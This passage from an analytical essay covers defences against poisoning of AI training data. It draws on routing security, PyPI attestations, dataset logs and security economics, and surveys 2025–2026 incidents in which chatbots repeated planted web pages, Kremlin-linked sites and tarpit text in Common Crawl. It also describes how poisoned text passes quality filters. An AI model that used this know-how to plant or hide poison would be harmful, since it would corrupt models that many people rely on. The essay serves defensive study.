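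Signing is easy to measure because the records are public. Madory and Snijders (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that on 1 May 2024 the share of signed routes passed half under IPv4, the older and more common address system. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found that 60.3 percent of the world's routes matched a signed record early this year, 37.7 percent had no record and 2.0 percent conflicted with one. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* reported that signed records covered 67.2 percent of address blocks by 26 July, down slightly from a month earlier because the number of blocks had grown faster than the number of records.

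There is no equivalent count of the networks that reject routes that conflict with a record. The best evidence is indirect. Kentik finds that these routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Fewer than two thirds of networks may be rejecting them, because a few large carriers pass routes to many smaller networks, and one carrier's refusal can protect all the networks that depend on it.

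Even some of those carriers were slow. Sparkle, one of the global carriers at the top of the system, did not begin rejecting routes that conflict with signed records until February 2026, nearly two years after most IPv4 routes had such records. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that Sparkle joined Deutsche Telekom, Bell Canada and others in rejecting these routes.

Free software made checking easier. The website ayuda.la shows network operators how to check the signed records with two free programs, Routinator and rpki-client. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public website that tracks which networks reject false routes, so customers can see whether their provider does.

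The effect of government pressure is harder to separate from other causes. The clearest case is China, where signed records covered 4 percent of routes in April 2026 and 81 percent by July. The national internet registry, CNNIC, published records for the country's main providers, and one of these records grew from 69 entries to 19,975. It is unclear whether the government ordered this, but a central body raised coverage in under four months to a level that China's networks had not reached in years. The records alone don't make Chinese networks reject anyone else's false routes. Coverage still varies widely between countries, and South Korea's is close to zero.

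RPKI checks which network a route starts from, but not the path it takes. A newer kind of signed record covers the path, but only 2.5 percent of networks had one in July, according to Ipregistry.

### Signatures that nobody checked

The Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes most free Python software, offered signatures for years, but they were little used. Maintainers could sign their files with PGP, an older system in which each person manages a secret key. PyPI dropped PGP signatures in May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reported that maintainers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 keys, only 36 percent of which could support a meaningful check. Even if those keys had produced all the signatures, the signatures would have covered just 0.3 percent of files.

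PyPI's replacement is the attestation, a signed record of which code repository and automated process published a file. In October 2024 PyPI's developers made attestations automatic for maintainers who use a common publishing setup, so most of them did not have to install anything or keep a key safe. The share of uploads with an attestation reached 17 percent in 2025 (PyPI, 2025).

That figure gives extra weight to projects that publish often. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the latest release of each package in four software registries, including PyPI, and found attestations on only 2.0 to 6.6 percent, depending on the registry.

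Verification by the recipient is still the greater weakness. Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped design the system, warned in *Attestations* (2024) that attestations protect people only if someone verifies them. Neither pip nor uv, the main installation tools, checks a publisher's recorded identity before installing a package, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*.

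In March 2026, attackers used a stolen login token to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package for working with language models. These versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM adopted the newer publishing system only after the attack. If its releases had already carried attestations, a careful user could have noticed that the malicious versions had skipped the usual process, but the standard tools would still have installed them.

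### Who could refuse unverified training data

An AI developer can't pressure websites the way Chrome did. Websites lose visitors when Chrome blocks them, but most lose nothing when a developer leaves them out of its training data, and some try to keep crawlers away. A developer that accepted only signed web pages would lose most of the web, and few sites would start signing.

Refusal puts more pressure on people who want others to use their data, such as dataset maintainers and commercial suppliers. A large developer could decline to buy data without a signed manifest and provenance records, and the supplier would then have to produce them or lose the sale.

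For free datasets, the closest equivalent to a browser is a download tool, such as img2dataset or Hugging Face's own tool. Hash checking in img2dataset is still optional. The developers of either tool could copy Chrome's approach by announcing a date and refusing datasets released after it without hashes, unless the user overrides the refusal.

Such a rule would be easier to escape than Chrome's, because a researcher can write a simple download script in an afternoon, while few people would change browsers to visit one website. Still, many users keep a tool's default settings, so maintainers who want a wide audience would have a reason to add hashes.

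### A public log for datasets

A hash is of limited use if a maintainer, or someone who has taken over the maintainer's account, can give different users different versions of a dataset, each with a matching hash. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed public logs modelled on Certificate Transparency. For an image dataset, the log would hold each image's address, caption and hash. They suggested something similar for datasets distributed as complete files and for the download tools.

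Their proposal is an outline. If it followed the certificate system closely, the work might be divided like this:

| Task | Web certificates | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Submit entries | Certificate authority | Dataset maintainer |
| Refuse anything unlogged | Browser | Download tool |
| Look for false entries | Website owner | Maintainer and outside researchers |
| Check the log itself | Independent monitors | Hosts, universities or large developers |

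The log would be small compared with the data. LAION-5B lists about 5 billion images, so its SHA-256 hashes would take up:

5 billion × 32 bytes = 160 gigabytes

The images themselves take up several hundred terabytes. If even 160 gigabytes were too much, the maintainer could log a single hash of each version's manifest. Users could still confirm that they had all received the same list.

Suppose a thief steals a maintainer's login and gives one company an altered version of the dataset. The company's download tool rejects any version that isn't in the log, so the thief has to log it, and the maintainer can then see a version that nobody on the team released. This works only if the maintainer checks the log, and a maintainer has less reason to check than a bank whose customers might send their passwords to a fake website.

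Outside researchers could use the log to find addresses whose domains have expired and captions that don't match their images. PyPI already checks periodically for expired domains as a security measure. A dataset maintainer could run the same check before each release and remove the affected links.

Like any integrity check, the log would miss text that was harmful from the start, such as a false Wikipedia edit or a planted comment. In the certificate system, website owners can easily recognise a false entry because they know which certificates they ordered, but nobody has a comparable list of what text should be on the web.

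Even small changes in wording change a text's hash, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods may suit only information with one fixed form, such as metadata and timestamps. A log could therefore reliably identify the file a developer downloaded, but not the passages that remain after filtering and rewriting.

It also would not show which models used that file. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed declarations of training datasets, partly to help investigate poisoning. It finds that CycloneDX, an existing format for listing the parts of a software product, has no systematic way to link a dataset to a particular model. Developers would have to make these declarations, and closed developers have so far avoided disclosing even much less detail than this.

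### When legitimate data changes

Certificates and routes suit strict checks because someone has the authority to say which ones are correct. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, and the holder of an address block decides which network may announce it. A web page also has an owner, but its correct content changes whenever the owner edits it.

The share of items that a strict check would refuse differs enormously between these systems.

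| Check | What it would refuse |
|---|---|
| Signed routes, early 2026 | 2.0% of routes |
| A stricter setting in pnpm, September 2026 | 1.6% of popular packages |
| Hashes for the image dataset CC3M, 2023 | 62% of images still online |

The second row comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which tested pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages. An optional setting in pnpm refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had. The setting blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. At least 994 public code repositories that use the setting now make an exception for that fix.

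Even a refusal rate of 1.6 percent led many users to add exceptions. Attackers could also have added the missing evidence and passed the check in most of the cases where it would otherwise have caught them. The mismatch rate for image hashes would have to fall far below 62 percent before a download tool could refuse every mismatch by default.

The comparison works much better for files that aren't supposed to change. Once Common Crawl has released a crawl file, or Hugging Face has stored a particular version of FineWeb, each file has one correct hash. A download tool could reject any copy whose hash doesn't match without discarding good data, since a mismatch would mean the copy was damaged, incomplete or altered.

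## Why those able to act have had little reason to

Hugging Face leaves version pinning off by default, and Common Crawl has apparently not published signed manifests, although both measures would be simple and inexpensive. The explanation probably lies in who would pay for them and who would benefit. Anderson and Moore argue in their 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. They write that a system is especially likely to fail when the person guarding it is not the person who suffers when it fails.

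One of their examples is cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was cheating or pay the money back. British banks usually got away with insisting that their machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and grew careless.

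An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. In 2000, a typical computer virus used infected machines to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. Anderson and Moore note that a computer owner might well have paid $20 to protect their own hard disk, but not to protect somebody else's website. Common Crawl is in much the same position, since poison in its archive harms other people's models.

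### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Protection often depends on several people. In the 2004 chapter *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian uses city walls to compare three ways their efforts can combine. If one wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work, protection depends on total effort. If the enemy can attack the wall at its lowest point, protection depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the best single effort, or "best shot".

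Each person in the model weighs the value of a working system against the cost of effort:

expected payoff = (chance the system works × its value to that person) − (cost per unit of effort × effort)

When protection depends on everyone's total effort, the party that benefits most relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride. That party ignores the benefit to the others, so the group gets less protection than it would choose together. The outcome is the same when protection depends on the single best effort. When protection depends on the weakest link, the party that benefits least relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by doing more than that party does.

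All three patterns occur between a web page and a finished model, though the matches are loose.

| Step | Closest pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating comments on websites | Weakest link | An attacker can skip protected sites |
| Publishing hashes or a list of bad pages | Best shot | One good list serves everyone |
| Searching for poisoned pages | Total effort | Each searcher can cover different pages |
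| Filtering text | Total effort | Filters at different stages add to each other |
| Combining datasets for training | Weakest link | One careless supplier may be enough |

Anyone who could filter shared training data can leave the work to somebody else. Varian finds that when one party acts before another and has less to gain relative to its costs, its best choice is to do nothing, because the other will step in. Common Crawl is in the first party's position because it gains little from clean text and publishes its archive before developers, who have much more to lose, begin to filter it.

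In Varian's model, the work may also fall to the party with more to gain relative to its costs, even when another party could do it at lower cost. Common Crawl, for example, could do it at lower cost by recording a poisoned page once for everyone.

Varian finds that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join, because the group is more likely to include someone with very little reason to make an effort. A developer that combines datasets takes on the same risk when it adds an eleventh supplier to ten careful ones.

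### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Twenty developers train on the same crawl. Each has a 2 percent chance every year of a poisoning incident that would cost it $30 million, so its expected loss is $600,000 a year. The crawl operator could introduce a measure that costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of an incident.

saving per developer = 0.01 × $30 million = $300,000 a year

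saving for all twenty = 20 × $300,000 = $6 million a year

The measure would cost $2 million and save the developers $6 million in total, but each would save only $300,000, so none would pay for it alone. The crawl operator would gain almost nothing. If its budget were similar to Common Crawl's, the measure would also cost more than all the operator's other work combined.

If the developers split the cost evenly, each would pay $100,000 and gain $200,000 overall. But a developer that refused to pay would keep the full $300,000 benefit as long as the others kept paying. The smallest group that could fund the measure and still gain is seven developers, at about $286,000 each. Such a group could be fairly stable, because if one member left, the other six would each have to pay $333,000, more than the benefit, and the arrangement would collapse. However, the other thirteen developers would get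 the protection for free, so every developer would rather be among them than in the group that pays.

Whether the measure is worth buying also depends on how well it works. If it stopped only a tenth of incidents, it would save each developer $60,000 and all twenty $1.2 million, so they would be right not to buy it, even jointly. It would have to stop at least a sixth of incidents to be worth $2 million a year to them.

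So far the example has covered only the developers. Suppose the incidents all come from one poisoned source, hit all twenty models in the same year, and cost users and the wider public another $500 million.

| Yearly saving | Measure stops half | Measure stops a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| All twenty developers | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| The public | $5 million | $1 million |
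| Developers and public | $11 million | $2.2 million |

When the public's losses are included, even the weaker measure is worth slightly more than its cost. The developers still have no financial reason to buy it unless somebody makes them pay for those losses. A failure that hits every model at once might even hurt each developer less than a failure of its model alone, because customers would have no better model to switch to.

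In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional account of 2028, a poisoned coding agent writes subtle security flaws into American software for nine months before its developer finds out. Banks, companies and government agencies then have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell safe code from flawed code. Only one model is poisoned, but most of the cost falls on people who had no say in how its developer checked the data.

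### Real incidents in 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows how realistic a 2 percent yearly chance is. The security company Vectra AI reports in its guide *Data poisoning* that the analyst and survey sources it checked contain no figure for how often poisoning happens. Few cases are known from 2025 and 2026, and in most of them the false text probably reached people through a chatbot's web search rather than its training.

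In 2026, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely named its author the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were repeating the claim, according to Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. No company trains and releases a model within a day, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching, rather than through training data as the title suggests. Search probably also explains how a group got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes that prank and a Reddit community for poisoning AI that attracted 46,000 followers in about seven months.

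The Pravda network, a group of websites linked to Russia, is a more serious attempt. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, warns that the network's articles may enter training data directly or through Wikipedia. Studies of chatbots' answers mostly point to search as the route. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. A later study in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, summarised by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5 percent of answers.

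The results vary so much partly because the researchers chose different questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used topics that mainstream news barely covers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. When other coverage is missing, a search returns the sites built to fill the gap.

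The sources AI assistants cite also vary by language. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. A citation doesn't mean the assistant repeated a falsehood. The share of answers citing such sources did not rise before the election, and the researchers mainly blame the way the assistants retrieve sources.

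The evidence for poisoned training is thinner. Pliny the Liberator's attack on DeepSeek R1 is still the clearest reported case of poisoning that changed a widely used model. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in China that plants false data and backdoors in large models, but the description is AI-generated and weak evidence of how the data got in. INSS lists three cases besides the Pravda network. One is Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that users corrupted in conversation in 2016. The other two, one involving Wikipedia and LAION and the other warfarin dosing, appear to be researchers' demonstrations.

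Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 for hostile text and found 564 distinct documents from three websites that run tarpits or poisoning tools. Of these documents, 14 came from Poison Fountain. The tools' own developers ran all three sites. The researchers had learned of the sites from Reddit, so their search would have missed operators who did not publicize what they were doing.

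A company that looked at this record would probably spend money on protecting search before training data. Checking the hashes of training files would not have stopped the hot-dog page or most of the Russian material. The small number of known incidents is therefore a good explanation for the lack of urgency, but it is much weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because a planted behaviour can stay hidden until somebody uses the trigger.

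### Other proposed causes

Harm from poisoned data is hard to trace, largely because developers don't publish or share the necessary records, and a company that can't be linked to the harm has little reason to start. Zhang and colleagues traced one page from the Nepenthes maze into FineWeb, but only because Common Crawl and FineWeb's developers both publish their data. Common Crawl's index listed 53 pages captured from the maze in 2025. The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of the crawls and found one of those pages, with a timestamp that matched Common Crawl's to the second. Companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store. Poison Fountain also generates new text for every request, so nobody can find its output by looking for copies of a known sample.

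Data loss explains why img2dataset leaves its hash check off, since in one old dataset the check would have rejected 62 percent of the images still online. It explains little else, because pinning a dataset loses no data, and neither would copying Wikipedia's articles in random order.

Developers who fear copyright lawsuits have good reason not to publish detailed records of their training data, and xAI is fighting in court to avoid making far vaguer disclosures. But a developer can check hashes and keep records without telling anyone. Some closed developers may already do so, in which case adoption is higher than it appears. Secrecy also can't explain slow adoption at Common Crawl, which publishes its whole archive.

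Banerjee and Aarne point out that a RAND report gives companies a detailed framework for preventing model theft, but that no equivalent exists for tampering. The lack of a standard probably holds back provenance records, which are most useful when everyone records the same details. It does little to justify missing hashes, because SHA-256 has been a standard for more than two decades.

**Liability for poisoning is unclear.** LAION withdrew its largest dataset at once after researchers found links to abuse images in it, and Common Crawl set up its opt-out registry after publishers made legal demands. Neither organisation faced a comparable legal threat over poisoning, and both have done less about it. The comparison is imperfect because abuse images harm real people and most poisoning is still hypothetical, but it suggests that these organisations can act quickly when they have a legal reason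 to.

### How much the available measures would stop

A simpler explanation for low adoption is that the available measures don't stop much of the poisoning that is likely to happen. An integrity check accepts any page that was harmful from the start, and filters do little better with well-written text. Zhang and colleagues ran poisoned documents from three published attacks, along with the clean originals, through public filtering procedures. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean documents never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

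Quality filters can rate poisoned text above ordinary web pages. The quality classifier for the DCLM dataset rated 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from a raw crawl. The full DCLM procedure removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text, but because of its format rather than its errors. Format also affects whether filters keep tarpit pages. In one test, FineWeb's filters kept 91.9 percent of pages whose paragraphs ended with a full stop, but only 16.4 percent of pages whose paragraphs did not.

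Language models aren't yet a reliable alternative for finding the errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same definitions of an error that three human reviewers had used. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the humans scored 0.92 with each other, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 with the humans. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also found that poison in fine-tuning data can survive defences applied to the data itself.

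These results suggest that some measures belong in the column of the invented example where a measure stops only a tenth of incidents. A developer could sensibly decline to pay for them. Wikimedia could make a similar argument about its English dumps, because Wikipedia is a small part of large datasets like Dolma 3.

But this explanation doesn't cover the easy measures that work well against a particular attack. Hashes reliably reveal changes to a file that isn't supposed to change, and randomizing when Wikipedia pages are copied would frustrate most attempts to time a malicious edit. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip comments from web pages before extracting the text. That would block planted comments however well written they were, but it would also remove some useful discussion. Zhang and colleagues recommend using public posts about poisoning tools as a warning,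 which would have identified all three sites they found in Common Crawl. This would miss secretive attackers, but it would take very little effort.

A measure can also be useful without stopping every attack. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if attacking costs more than defending, relative to what each side stands to gain. A modest obstacle might therefore discourage a prankster, though probably not a government.

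If Banerjee and Aarne are right to doubt that the market will pay for the research, weak incentives are also part of the reason the tools are weak. The lack of good tools best explains why raw web text has so little protection, since nobody can reliably recognise poison in it. Effective checks already exist for fixed files, so weak incentives better explain why adoption has lagged there.

### Six remedies and whom they would move

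| Remedy | Whose behaviour it would change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funding | Crawl operators | Enough developers willing to pay |
| Safe defaults | Users who never change a setting | A few tool developers |
| Purchasing conditions | Developers and data suppliers | Evidence that a buyer can check |
| Liability | Whoever a court can hold responsible | Traceable harm and a standard of care |
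| Insurance | Developers who want cheaper cover | Loss records and separate risks |
| Mandates | Everyone the law covers | A measure worth requiring |

Shared funding would give the crawl operator a reason to act, which it now lacks. The Frontier Model Forum could collect the money, since it already brings together large competing AI developers. A contract for a specific job, such as producing signed manifests, would be better than a general donation, because publishers already accuse Common Crawl of depending on AI companies. Developers outside the Forum would still benefit without paying.

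**Safe defaults** need far fewer people to agree. Anderson and Moore warn that a protective technology may never spread if it helps only once many others have adopted it, because everyone waits for someone else to go first. SSH, a system for secure remote logins, avoided this problem because the first companies to install it benefited immediately. Pinning also benefits early adopters, since a developer who pins a dataset can repeat an experiment on exactly the same data whether or not anyone else pins theirs. Defaults would have less effect on large companies that write their own tools.

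**Purchasing conditions** face a problem economists call a market for lemons. Anderson and Moore give the example of a town where 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and buyers can't tell them apart. Nobody with a good car will sell at the average price of $1,500, so only the bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers of access to a closed model can't see how carefully its developer checked the data, so they have no reason to pay more for careful checking. A contract condition, like those the US Defense Department is preparing, would change this only if it required the developer to provide evidence, such as test results for its filters.

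Varian shows that when protection depends on total effort, whoever could have prevented a failure most cheaply should be liable for a fine equal to everyone else's losses. Taken literally, that could often mean fining Common Crawl. In the invented example, the developers' losses alone would come to $600 million, and an operator with a yearly revenue of $1.5 million would close down long before it could pay that much.

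A negligence rule would be more practical. A court sets a reasonable level of care, and only those who fall short of it have to pay. Varian finds that this also works for weakest-link protection, whereas strict liability, which makes people pay however careful they were, does not. For a developer, reasonable care might mean comparing downloads with published hashes and recording where each document came from. The victim would still have to show which data caused the harm, so a developer with poor records would be harder to sue. The law could remove that advantage by treating missing records as negligence in themselves.

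**Insurance** could reward careful developers with lower premiums, but insurers would struggle with losses that hit many developers at once. An insurer covering all twenty developers in the example would expect to pay out $12 million in an average year. If incidents struck each developer independently, it would pay more than $90 million in fewer than one year in a thousand. If the incidents instead came from a shared poisoned crawl and hit all twenty together, it would pay $600 million in about one year in fifty. Anderson and Moore made the same point in 2006 about computer worms and viruses, which can hit many policyholders at once. Without figures on how often poisoning happens, an insurer would also have to guess what premium to charge.

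Mandates are the only remedy that would reach developers who would never act voluntarily, but they can also force wasteful spending. A law requiring the weaker measure in the example would make developers spend $2 million to save themselves $1.2 million, which is worthwhile only if the public's losses are as large as the example assumes. Regulators could more easily justify requiring record-keeping first, because records are useful even when no filter can recognise the poison, and they would give courts and insurers evidence they now lack.

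### The danger of stronger chokepoints

Several of these remedies would make a few organisations even more important. Anderson and Moore observe that companies increasingly use security systems to control other people as well as to keep intruders out. They also say that platforms commonly neglect security while attracting users, then add too much of it later to make leaving difficult. If download tools refused any dataset that Hugging Face hadn't verified, smaller hosts would suffer and Hugging Face could charge for verification, though there is no sign that it plans to.

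The music industry had a similar experience. Record companies wanted software that restricted copying, and in January 2005 Varian predicted that the software would help technology companies more than record companies. By the end of the year, music publishers were complaining that Apple took too large a share of online sales.

A list of withdrawn pages would also give its keeper power over what developers train on. Governments and companies might press Common Crawl to list pages that merely embarrass them, and developers who applied the list automatically might not notice. An attacker who gained control of the list could use it to remove accurate pages from many training sets at once. Such a break-in is a realistic worry, since intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 gained write access to some of its internal systems.

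Relying on one shared filter would be risky too. When Zhang and colleagues put the same set of tarpit pages through three public filtering procedures, FineWeb's kept 91.9 percent, C4's kept 49.2 percent and DCLM's kept none. A page that gets into one dataset may not get into another, but if every developer used the same filter, an attacker would need to design pages to pass only that one.

However, leaving Common Crawl unprotected would not make anyone less dependent on it. The objection also applies less to publishing signed hashes, which gives Common Crawl hardly any new power because anyone can keep a copy and decide what to do about a mismatch. Withdrawing pages gives it considerably more power. It could limit that power by stating a reason for every withdrawal, letting users ignore the list of withdrawn pages and hearing appeals from site owners, but its team of 18 could not handle many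 appeals.
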